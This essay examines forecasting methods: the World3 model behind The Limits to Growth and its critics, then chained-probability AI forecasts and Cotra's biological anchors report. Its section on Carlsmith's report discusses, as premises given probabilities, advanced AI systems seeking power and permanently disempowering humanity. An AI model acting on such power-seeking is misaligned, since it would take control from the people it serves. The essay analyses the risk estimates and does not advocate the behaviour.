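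The conclusions at the front of the book are less guarded. The first is that, if present trends continue, the world will reach the limits to growth within the next hundred years, and "the most probable result" will be a sudden and uncontrollable decline in population and industry. The book later states that without major changes growth "will certainly stop" within the next century. These are statements about probability, but the team had not assigned probabilities to any of their assumptions. They were confident because they had chosen optimistic values wherever they were in doubt and had left out wars and epidemics.

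A passage in the middle of the book further weakens the first conclusion. The team expected people to change their behaviour greatly once incomes and population started to fall, but did not try to model those changes. They therefore considered the model valid only up to the point where growth ends and collapse begins. The headline claim is about the collapse, but by the team's own account the model could support only a claim that growth would end, not one about what the decline would be like.

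The Club of Rome went further in a commentary printed at the back. It said it aimed to provide "warnings of potential world crisis", called a rapid and radical correction humanity's primary task, and wanted significant change "during this decade". The scenario with the 25-year delay suggests that acting early is better, but no run of the model produces a ten-year deadline. Some of the roughly 40 people who read a draft objected that the team had underestimated new technology or undiscovered minerals. The Club answered that these would probably only postpone the crisis.

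This shows that the sponsor wanted a warning. That is a reason to examine the model closely, but it doesn't prove that the team chose its assumptions to produce one. Meadows and colleagues acknowledge that others had reached similar conclusions before them. They defend the model by arguing that politicians will make decisions about the future anyway, using mental models that nobody can inspect, whereas a computer can trace the consequences of written assumptions without error. Most of the tests described below depended on their 1974 technical report, which published the program and the data behind it.

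As critics complained, according to the American Scientist column, nobody needs elaborate computing to show that exponential growth cannot go on forever. The model was more useful for showing how delays can cause a collapse where one might expect a gentle levelling off, and how a remedy for one shortage can bring on another. The columnist agreed with the book's message about limits but called the model "more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument". He noted that the modellers denied making predictions but offered the results as a guide to policy. Forrester, for instance, recommended to a congressional committee that governments curtail investment in industry and food production to slow population growth.

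Press coverage and later retellings changed the claim again. Three economists who reviewed the book for *The New York Times* in 1972 wrote that every simulation ended in collapse. This was true of the runs without limits on growth but not of the stable ones. According to Turner, the reviewers also treated a US Bureau of Mines figure on mineral reserves as the book's own forecast. Over the following decades, many writers, and a 2002 report by the United Nations Environment Programme, claimed that the book had predicted collapse by 2000, but the economy is still growing in that year in all the scenarios. These errors made the forecast sound more alarming, but also made it easy to dismiss once 2000 passed without a collapse.

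### Nordhaus and the missing data

In 1973 the economist William Nordhaus, whose climate-economy model Pindyck later criticized, published "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data", a hostile review of Forrester's World2. In an interview with Oltmans in *On Growth* (1974), Nordhaus again said he was referring mainly to World2, because it was the only model generally available. His objections apply to World3 to varying degrees.

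Nordhaus's first objection was that Forrester had population growing faster as people became richer, when almost every empirical study had found the opposite. When Nordhaus built a simplified version of World2 and replaced rapid population growth with zero growth or a slight decline, the simulated world became richer than any in history. He wrongly thought that the Meadows model, World3, had the same flaw. In World3, people want fewer children as industrial output per person rises, after a delay of a generation or two, and the Meadows team supported this with data from many countries.

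Nordhaus also objected that the models left out technical progress. Past studies had found that output per unit of labour, capital, land and resources had risen by 1.5% to 3% a year for a century. This objection applies better to World3, for the reason given above, although World3 allows for improvements in farming and some progress in mining.

His third complaint was that people in the model never adapt. When a material becomes scarce, its price should rise, leading firms to economise, recycle or switch to something else. Nordhaus compared Forrester's people to lemmings going over a cliff. World3 includes some adaptation, since food shortages draw investment into farming and scarce resources cost more to extract. But it treats coal, oil, iron, aluminium and building stone as one generic resource, so nobody in the model can respond to a shortage of one by using more of another. Turner points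 out that a single stock can represent either of two extremes, but the real world lies somewhere between them. The stock should reflect the scarcest material if materials cannot replace one another, and the total of them all if they can replace one another freely.

Nordhaus's broadest criticism was that nobody would listen to a man who announced that everyone would be dead in a hundred years, but "the computer somehow lends a dignity" to the same announcement. He also thought that nobody, including its builder, could understand a model with 43 nonlinear relations. He and James Tobin had studied growth and resources with models of one or two equations, fitted to American data.

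The charge that the models had no data is more justified for World2 than for World3. According to Nordhaus, *World Dynamics* cited no scientific studies, whereas the World3 team drew on a large body of published figures. But many of the team's parameters came from a single source or from intuition, and they did no statistical analysis of the errors. The American Scientist columnist says the most careful case against the model came from a University of Sussex group in *Models of Doom* (1973), a critique longer than *The Limits to Growth* itself. Forrester and the World3 team answered their critics just as heatedly and stood by their models.

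### Changing the parameters

The team usually answered doubts about data by saying that the structure of the feedback loops matters far more than the numbers. Different numbers, they wrote, might change the date of a collapse but would not prevent it. Vermeulen and de Jongh tested this in 1976 by altering each parameter slightly to find the ones the model was most sensitive to, then changing several together. According to Heath and colleagues, the pair found that changing just three parameters by 10% each in the simulated year 1975 averted the population collapse.

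The three parameters were the capital needed per unit of output, the average lifetime of that capital, and the share of industrial output that people consume instead of investing. All three affect how quickly industry grows:

growth rate of capital = share reinvested ÷ capital per unit of output − 1 ÷ lifetime of capital

Because the growth rate is the difference between two larger numbers, small changes in each can alter it a great deal. Suppose that people consume 40% of industrial output, industry reinvests 35%, and the rest goes to farms and services. If it takes three units of capital to produce one unit of output a year, and capital lasts 14 years, industry grows by about 4.5% a year. If consumption and the capital requirement each rise by a tenth, the lifetime falls by a tenth, and the extra consumption comes out of reinvestment, growth falls to about 1.5% and the doubling time rises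 from about 15 years to about 48.

These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest why three small changes could have such a large effect. They also suggest a defence of the model, because if the 10% changes work by slowing industrial growth, they resemble the policy the book recommends and may have delayed the collapse beyond 2100 rather than prevented it. That would fit the team's claim that numbers affect only the timing. Even so, anyone using the model to judge whether a collapse will come before 2100 would need to know three economic quantities to within 10% over many decades.

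Heath and colleagues later ran the first full Monte Carlo simulation of World3 that they knew of, with a million runs of the model. They calculated each parameter's spread from the original data where possible. Otherwise they assigned one, usually 15% to 20% for a parameter based on intuition or a single source and less for those with more sources. They admit that these assigned figures are essentially arbitrary.

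The exact values varied widely across runs. The standard deviation of population reached 0.43 times the 1970 population, or about 1.5 billion people. For 2030, the middle 90% of runs spanned a range of 3.76 billion. Pollution was much more uncertain, with a standard deviation of 3.6 times the 1970 level. But more than 95% of the runs had nearly the same shape, with growth followed by decline. In two of the 100 plotted runs, the population instead rose slowly throughout the century.

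This result is compatible with Vermeulen and de Jongh's, despite the apparent contradiction, because Heath and colleagues drew each parameter independently. If three parameters each have a standard deviation of 10%, the chance that all of them shift by at least 10% in the required directions is about one in 250, so a random search will rarely find that combination. In a real economy, however, a change in investment habits or in the durability of machines could easily move several of these parameters together.

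The simulation also kept the model's structure fixed. World3 has no renewable resources that could replace the shrinking stock of nonrenewable ones, and Heath and colleagues write that this makes a collapse "nearly guaranteed". The runs therefore agree mainly because of the model's equations, and their agreement is little evidence of how probable a real collapse is. Adding renewable energy would improve the chances of a stable outcome but wouldn't ensure it. Heath and colleagues cite another model in which total energy production drops sharply after 2060 despite strong growth in renewables.

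### What the later data can test

Turner compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three of the original scenarios: the standard run, the "comprehensive technology" run that combines all the technical remedies, and a "stabilized world" in which people also limit growth. This was a fairer test than a comparison with 1900 to 1970, because the team had used data from that earlier period to set the model's parameters. The table shows the difference between each scenario and the observed value in 2000. Ranges are given where the quantity can be measured in different ways.

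| Quantity | Standard run | Comprehensive technology | Stabilized world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0% | 0% | −25% |
| Birth rate | +15% | +5% | −30% |
| Death rate | +40% | −10% | 0% |
| Food per person | −5% | +100% | +25% |
| Industrial output per person | +5% | +35% | +10% |
| Services per person | −5% to +30% | +35% to +80% | +45% to +90% |
| Resources remaining | −25% to −5% | 0% to +30% | −10% to +20% |
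| Pollution | +15% | −55% | −55% |

The standard run fits best overall, and Turner concluded that the data gave "considerable but not complete confirmation" of overshoot and collapse. A writer on the website Resilience went further, calling the standard run "the most successful econometric projection ever made".

The fit supports the growth phase of the model but provides little evidence about the collapse, because the rules that cause the collapse had barely taken effect by 2000. In World3, extraction becomes expensive only after about half the resources are gone, and Turner estimated that between 76% and 91% remained. Pollution cuts life expectancy by 10% only at 40 times its 1970 level, and Turner put the actual level at less than three times. A version of the model with much milder forms of both rules would not collapse, yet it would match the data for those 30 years about equally well.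 As Heath and colleagues observe, a plain exponential curve, which never turns down, would also fit population and industrial output so far.

Turner anticipated part of this objection. He argued that the sectors of World3 are so closely linked that a serious flaw in one should cause errors in the others. His own results include a counterexample. The simulated death rate in 2000 was 40% too high and the birth rate 15% too high, but the simulated population was almost exactly right because the two errors cancelled.

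The trends fit less well than the levels. In 2000 the standard run was depleting resources between about 1.8 and five times as fast as the data indicated, and depletion causes the collapse in that run. The data also required strong assumptions. Turner treated minerals as unlimited and counted only energy resources, for which his high estimate was two and a half times his low one. For pollution he used the atmospheric concentration of carbon dioxide in excess of 300 parts per million, since few other pollutants had long enough global records.

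When Heath and colleagues extended the comparison to about 2017, population was about 11% above the standard run, industrial output per person had begun to exceed the run's values, and far more resources remained than in the run. They noted that the decline could still come, because the world had not yet used enough resources to trigger it. The delay is therefore compatible with the model, but data from these years could not have refuted it. In their view, only an actual collapse could begin to validate the standard run, and by then it would be too late to avoid one.

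In 2021, Gaya Herrington compared newer data with four scenarios from the 2004 version of the model, and the standard run was no longer one of the two closest. The closest were a run with doubled resources, which collapses because of pollution, and the comprehensive technology run, which in that version declines without collapsing. Since the data fit both, the comparison doesn't show which of these futures to expect.

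In 2023, Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the parameters of the updated model until its output matched recent data more closely. Most of the peaks were higher and came a few years later, but the simulation still ended in overshoot and collapse. Like the Monte Carlo study, the recalibration changed the numbers but kept the feedback structure, so it could not show whether that structure is right.

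## Multiplied probabilities in forecasts about AI

World3 combined guesses through about 150 linked equations. People forecasting AI have often used the simpler method of the Drake equation, in which they list the conditions an event requires, estimate a probability for each and multiply the probabilities. Some have used it to argue that there is a worrying chance AI will end human control of the future by 2070, while others have used it to argue that AI able to do most human work will almost certainly not arrive by 2043.

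The multiplication is valid only if each probability is conditional, which means that it assumes all the earlier conditions already hold:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

If two flights from a foggy airport each have a 50% chance of leaving, the chance that both leave is closer to 50% than to 25%, because fog that grounds one will usually ground the other.

### Carlsmith's six premises

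Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known calculation of this kind. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimates the probability that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The systems he considers outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

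He gave 65% to the premise that these systems become possible and affordable, and 80% to strong incentives to build them. The next premise is that systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do so but still look attractive to deploy. He gave this 40%, partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems in advance. If all three premises hold, he thought it 65% likely that deployed systems would cause over $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, and 40% likely that such damage, if it occurred, would grow into the disempowerment of nearly everyone. A trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so damage on that scale would not automatically lead to disempowerment. He gave 95% to the final premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it would destroy humanity's long-term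 potential.

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. An average probability of 46% per premise gives the low figure, and an average of 86% gives the high one. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly" and said his main point was that the risk was disturbingly large.

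In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. Unlike the earlier 5%, which came from a published calculation, the new figure is only his overall judgement. The note gives no new values for the premises, so a reader can't tell which of them he had changed his mind about.

Other people have assigned their own probabilities to the same six premises. Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, did so without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, or about 4% after reconsidering one premise. Most of the others got results further from Carlsmith's. The table includes estimates from two of the report's reviewers, the philosopher David Thorstad and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* project. It also includes the median answers of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, which Carlsmith published in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking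 AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
| Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
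| Nearly all humans lose power permanently | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.00002% |
| Own overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

Kokotajlo's overall estimate is about three million times Thorstad's. The list of premises therefore puts almost no limit on the result, which depends on who assigns the probabilities.

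### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Open Philanthropy later held an essay contest on the future of AI. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, entered *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). The paper estimated the chance of artificial general intelligence that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at or below a human cost of $25 an hour.

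| Step, given the ones above it | Probability by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| A massive increase in production of chips and power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% |
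| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% |
| Product | 0.4% |

The five technical steps alone multiply to about 1.1%, and the five possible derailments reduce that to 0.4%.

The paper's title matches its estimate only under this demanding definition. In the forum discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Sanders said that he and Allyn-Feuer would have given higher probabilities for AI as smart as humans, or for AI that more than doubled world output. They also expected "stunning advancements" before 2043, so the title does not mean that AI will progress slowly.

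The lowest value in the table, 16% for running costs, relies on an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. A critic in the discussion objected that, by the same estimate, matching human vision should take millions of times more computation than anyone had ever used, yet AI systems already matched people on many visual tasks. Sanders replied that they did not think AI had to simulate neurons precisely. The critic then asked where the estimate came from, if not from the computation needed to simulate neurons.

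Evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears mainly on the first two steps, algorithms and learning speed. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, covers fast-growing AI revenue, a mathematical breakthrough at OpenAI and signs that AI may be starting to build itself, but also notes that AI still struggles to run a business. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026.

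This evidence makes 60% for algorithms look too low, but it is less informative about learning speed. Sanders argued in 2023 that AI learns quickly where a computer can easily simulate the task and score the result, as in Go, and slowly where it can't, as in driving. Software can often check code and mathematical proofs easily, so he would have expected fast progress there, but running a business offers no such feedback.

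The other steps are harder to check. The $25 step concerns the price of an hour of human-level work across nearly all jobs, and a system that can't do a job has no hourly price for it, so a falling price for AI output does not settle the step. A war or pandemic could still cause a delay at any time before 2043.

The table does show how new evidence would change the forecast. Raising the first two steps to 90% each lifts the product from 0.4% to about 1.3%, which contradicts the title. Raising the cost step to 90% as well gives about 8%. Even with all three steps certain, the product is only about 10%, because the remaining doubts concern robots, factories and politics.

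### How the number of steps affects the product

Multiplying many moderate probabilities always gives a small number, so neither product depends much on unusual pessimism or optimism in the individual guesses.

| Probability of each step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 73% | 53% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 51% | 26% | 11% |
| 0.6 | 22% | 5% | 0.6% |

When a forecast multiplies the probabilities of ten steps, lowering each from 0.9 to 0.6 makes the result more than fifty times smaller. Few people could say with confidence whether a step in the development of AI deserves 0.6 or 0.8, but using 0.8 for all ten steps gives a result almost eighteen times larger than using 0.6.

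The two AI forecasts fit this table closely. Carlsmith's premises have a geometric mean of 61%, so six steps of 61% each would give the same product. The figure for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders is 58%. Carlsmith would have got 0.7% instead of 5% with ten steps of 61%. The forecasts concern different events, so the products need not agree, but most of the gap between them comes from the number of steps.

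The point estimates also hide uncertainty, as they do in the Drake equation. Sanders wrote that the product was small because he and Allyn-Feuer were uncertain about each step, and he thought his critic was more confident than they were. But their uncertainty about ten steps made them more than 99% sure of the conclusion, which is reasonable only if the event requires all ten steps and each probability is properly conditioned on the earlier ones.

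### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the misuse of such chains the "multiple-stage fallacy". *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, by the programmer Jeff Kaufman (2016), quotes his account at length and answers it. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six "stages of doom" that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Even odds at each stage give a 1.6% chance of surviving all six, and Trump won.

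Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people don't condition each step's probability on the success of the earlier steps. Suppose that AI progress is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success if it is easy and a 25% chance if it is hard. Any one step then has a 60% chance, and multiplying ten of these gives 0.6%. The correct answer is about 30%, because if progress is easy, all ten steps will probably succeed. The conditional probabilities rise from 60% for the first step to 80% for the second and 90% for the third, as each success makes it more likely that progress is easy. Yudkowsky thinks that people who only imagine the early successes raise their later estimates too little, even when they know the rule.

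His next complaint is that people treat every step as required when the event could happen by other routes. The critic of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a mathematical example. If success requires the sum of five independent, normally distributed quantities to exceed its average, the chance is 50%. If each quantity must exceed its own average, the chance is only 1 in 32, or about 3%, because a high value for one can't compensate for a low value for another. In AI development, better algorithms can make up for fewer chips, and cleverer AI can work with clumsier robots.

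Yudkowsky also observes that people avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who gives each of ten steps a probability of no more than 80%, then multiplies them, will give the whole event at most an 11% chance. A motivated sceptic can therefore make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into more steps.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the first two complaints. They said they had estimated each step assuming the earlier ones succeeded, which made them much more optimistic about chip factories and more worried about war. They also said their steps were general enough to cover different routes. Another critic doubted that the probabilities were consistently conditional, because a pandemic could derail little once all the technical steps had succeeded. Sanders answered that they expected AGI to exist well before it became cheap and widespread enough to count as transformative, which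 would leave time for a disruption.

That reply addresses the order of events but not the trade-offs. How much chip production is needed depends on how efficient the algorithms are, so a single threshold for each will miss some combinations that succeed. The critic also pointed out that the 70% for war is a reason to expect delay, and that the table has no matching entries for surprises that could speed up progress.

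There is some evidence of the bias among forecasters who used Carlsmith's premises. The superforecasters' overall estimate was five times the product of their medians for the premises, and Kokotajlo's was about one and a half times the product of his own probabilities. Neither gap proves that multiplying probabilities misled them, because the medians may combine different people's views and a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. Carlsmith acknowledged the second possibility in his report, where he called estimates based on his premises lower bounds and added a percentage point or two to his own.

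### The case for breaking a forecast into steps

Yudkowsky's other example of the fallacy was Kaufman's own estimate of the chance that cryonics works, that is, that future doctors revive people frozen after death. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, that he saw only one realistic route, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He conceded that in his first version the various "other" reasons for failure had added up to 75%, which he later corrected. He also pointed out that businesses routinely multiply the share of customers who get through each stage of a sale, and that this works much better than guessing the overall rate. This is a weaker defence of AI forecasts than it looks, because a business can measure each stage thousands of times.

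In the comments on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith defended his method by arguing that a single overall guess has biases too, since a person who guesses directly may overlook how many things have to happen. He tried to test for bias by merging his six premises into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he chose the new probabilities to be consistent with the old ones and admitted that he had grown used to the longer version, so the test was not independent.

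Reversing the chain can create the opposite bias. Nate Soares, a reviewer who put the risk above 77%, thought survival, rather than catastrophe, required many things to go right. If survival requires ten steps at 90% each, the chance of catastrophe is 65%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns about this kind of argument, in which small overestimates for many separate routes to an outcome add up to a large total.

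The best evidence that decomposition is useful is what it revealed about the superforecasters. Although their overall figure was only 1%, they gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith did to the first three premises, whose product was twice his. They gave lower ones only to the premises about what would happen after deployment. They gave 40% to the premise that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe, which Carlsmith regards as largely a question of ethics. From the breakdown, he could also see that they had given 80% to his advanced systems by 2070 but only 40% to AGI by the same date. The definitions differ, but he questioned whether they differ enough to explain the gap.

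Sanders asked his critic to give his own probabilities for the ten steps, but the critic said he could not because he didn't know exactly what several of the steps meant. They still agreed that they differed most over how quickly AI would speed up its own development. The table has no row for automated research, which the critic thought would bring forward nearly everything else, including the robots and the chips.

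## The biological anchors report and its mid-century date

Carlsmith, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders began by asking how likely each step towards advanced AI was. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, began with a measurable quantity, the computation used to train an AI system. She estimated how much a sufficiently capable system would need, using the human brain and its evolution as guides, and then when a developer could afford it. Her model gave a 50% chance that this would happen by about 2052.

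Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times as fast, or roughly 30% a year instead of 3%. She shared the work on the forum LessWrong in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), warning that it might contain errors and asking readers not to post its key graphs on Facebook or Twitter. The report became influential anyway. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander calls it "the landmark AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s".

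### Six estimates of the computation required

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. It measures computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. The largest training runs of the time used about 10²³ FLOP. Cotra considers six hypotheses, each a probability distribution centred on an estimate from biology, and weights them by how plausible she finds them.

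| Hypothesis | Biological guide | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | The brain, with feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The information in the human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The brain, with feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The brain, with feedback over months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
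| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | | More than evolution | 10% |

Summaries of the report differ on the number of anchors. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, counts four biological quantities (evolution, lifetime, brain and genome). Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists six hypotheses, because Cotra splits the brain estimate into three. Alexander counts five, and gives the evolution figure as 10⁴⁵ FLOP instead of 10⁴¹.

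Some of the anchors are simple multiplications. For evolution, Cotra assumes that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any one time and that the average one had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, performing about 10,000 operations a second. Nervous systems have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total is 10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations. Later upper bounds based on calories and on brains' energy use came to 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰. The lifetime anchor multiplies 10¹⁵ operations a second, her estimate for a human brain, by a billion seconds to get 10²⁴. She then multiplies this by 1,000, "somewhat arbitrarily", because AI systems need far more examples than a child does.

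The three brain hypotheses matter most, with 65% of the weight between them. They use the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, which Cotra puts at 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain. P is the number of adjustable connections in its neural network, about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. K × Pᵅ is the number of examples the network must learn from, with K about 1,700 and α about 0.8, values she took from experiments on how networks scale. H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback after every word, but feedback for one that runs a company might take years.

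With a horizon of one year, or 3 × 10⁷ seconds, the formula gives about 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP, close to the long-horizon median. Training compute is proportional to H, so a horizon of half a minute would require a millionth as much. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible.

Her argument for a long horizon starts from how slowly AI systems learned. AlphaStar trained on 400,000 years of play in the video game StarCraft, whereas a human professional needs a few years. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution probably produced that ability by selecting over generations that lasted months or years, so training might need equally slow feedback.

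She also listed reasons to expect a shorter horizon. A supervisor can reward a promising step immediately, as parents praise a child for brushing their teeth long before it benefits them. Skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. OpenAI's program for the game Dota played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about 20 minutes. Its quick combat skills made up for its mediocre strategy.

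Cotra shows by example how little argument could settle about the effective horizon. In the example, some fraction of the training examples concern skills that show results within a second, the same fraction of the remainder concern skills that take ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 4.4 years if that fraction is 20% and 15 minutes if it is 80%.

The formula let her check the hypotheses against experience. She estimated that teaching a model to learn unfamiliar video games as fast as a person would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million, so it was unsurprising that nobody had done it. If the number of examples depended on the size of the genome instead, the same training would cost little more than $2 million. Researchers had tried and failed to produce such models, and she counted their failure as substantial evidence against the genome hypothesis.

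She also trimmed the low end of every distribution. If 10²³ FLOP were enough, she reasoned, some company would already have trained a transformative model, so she gave amounts that small no probability and lowered the probability of amounts up to 10²⁷. The weights are her judgement. She thought there was an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount or less would be enough, but could see how someone else might say one in three.

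### From a requirement to a date

The required computation falls as algorithms improve, while the amount a developer can afford rises as hardware gets cheaper and budgets grow. The model's date for each hypothesis is the first year in which a developer can afford the required computation.

For algorithms, Cotra assumed that the requirement halves every two to three and a half years, depending on the hypothesis, and capped the total improvement. The medium-horizon requirement, for example, halves every two years but can fall only 1,000-fold by 2100. For hardware, she weighed a recent trend, in which computation per dollar doubled about every three and a half years, against a much longer, faster one. She also expected a one-time sixfold gain from chips designed for AI, with threefold from more efficient communication between parts and twofold from less precise arithmetic. For spending, she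 guessed that the largest unpublished training run had already cost $2 million to $8 million, and she expected budgets to grow quickly until the size of the economy limited them.

A simplified calculation for the medium-horizon hypothesis shows how this leads to a mid-century date. By an optimistic estimate, $3 million bought about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. The hypothesis requires 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, or 100 billion times as much.

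| Source of the increase | Factor |
|---|---|
| Algorithms improve up to the ceiling, by about 2040 | 1,000 |
| Computation per dollar doubles ten times | 1,000 |
| Spending on one run rises from $3 million to $300 billion | 100,000 |
| Product | 100 billion |

Starting in 2020, ten doublings of computation per dollar would take until 2045 if each took two and a half years, or until 2055 if each took three and a half.

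The other hypotheses widen the range of dates but hardly affect the median. Those with lower requirements have a combined weight of 35%, as do those with higher requirements if one includes the 10% for "none of these". The middle of the combined distribution therefore falls within the medium-horizon hypothesis, as it would if Cotra had used that hypothesis alone. According to *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's earlier review on Astral Codex Ten, the model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

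Most of Cotra's discretionary choices pushed these dates later. She assumed slower algorithmic progress than her main source had measured, and the trimming and the thousandfold increase in the lifetime anchor both raised the requirement. She saw straightforward ways to improve on evolution but left that anchor unchanged, partly as "an easy fudge" for things she might have omitted. She kept the horizon fixed, though she expected researchers to find ways to shorten it over time. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if none of her hypotheses held. She gives reasons for these choices, several of them good, but together the choices make 2052 a cautious estimate rather than a neutral midpoint.

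### The dates Cotra and Karnofsky gave

The headline claim matched the model's output unusually well. The best-guess version gave a probability of about 46% by 2050, and Hadshar reports that Cotra's own median was 2050. In August 2022, Cotra published some updates to the model and moved her median to 2040.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, did most to bring the work to a wider audience. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on Cold Takes, he called it, with caveats, the most informative forecast of transformative AI he knew of. His own estimates were more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The model gave 18% by 2036 and almost 80% by 2100, and its median was about eight years earlier than his. Karnofsky made the model's result less dramatic, whereas the Club of Rome had attached a ten-year deadline to World3.

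### "The trick that never works"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who described the multiple-stage fallacy, replied to Cotra in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He doubted that anyone could infer how much computation an AI system needs from the computation in brains, genomes or evolution. He also expected researchers to find a different approach that would make the calculation irrelevant, just as engineers in 1920 could build an aeroplane that nobody could have built in 1900.

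He added that biological estimates tend to put AI about 30 years away, no matter when somebody makes them. Cotra's median was 32 years away. In the dialogue imagined in Astral Codex Ten, he predicts that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another estimate that puts AI 30 years away and is just as informative as hers.

The defender in the dialogue answers that Cotra's method would also have pointed to around 2050 if someone had applied it earlier. If so, an estimate made in 1990 would have been 60 years ahead, and the date does not keep receding. The date could still be wrong, since all the calculations would share the same anchors. Cotra's later revision is better evidence against a receding date, because her median was 30 years away in 2020 and 18 years away two years later.

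In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky argued that most of the critique addressed assumptions Cotra had not made about how people would develop transformative AI. Her model estimates when a brute-force route will become affordable and uses that date as a proxy for when transformative AI will arrive. If someone finds a cheaper route first, it will arrive sooner.

That reply weakens the median as a prediction, and Karnofsky did not defend it as one. In the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the critics' specific objections but still found the method useful for setting limits. The range is wide, with 69 years between the dates by which the model gives AI a 10% and an almost 80% chance of arriving. The late limit is better supported than the early one. If an expensive route will work by a certain year,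 AI can arrive no later than that, but a cheaper route could produce it sooner, so the method can't rule out an early date. Yudkowsky thought AI would come early, so this defence did not settle their main disagreement.

### The inputs that decided the result

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that, despite its many anchors, the model was little more than an assumption that Moore's law, the steady fall in the price of computation, would continue. With enough decades of exponential growth, even re-running evolution becomes affordable. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten that every forecast has background assumptions, such as no meteor striking Earth, and that working out a date from them is still useful.

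The comparison with a meteor is weak because the date depends directly on how fast hardware improves. In the example above, if hardware prices stayed at their 2020 level, the medium-horizon run would cost $300 trillion even after all the algorithmic gains. Nostalgebraist was right that the result depends on exponential trends, but hardware is only one of them, and spending contributes the largest factor.

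Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component. Nostalgebraist praised her openness about this but complained that "she spent time on the wrong things".

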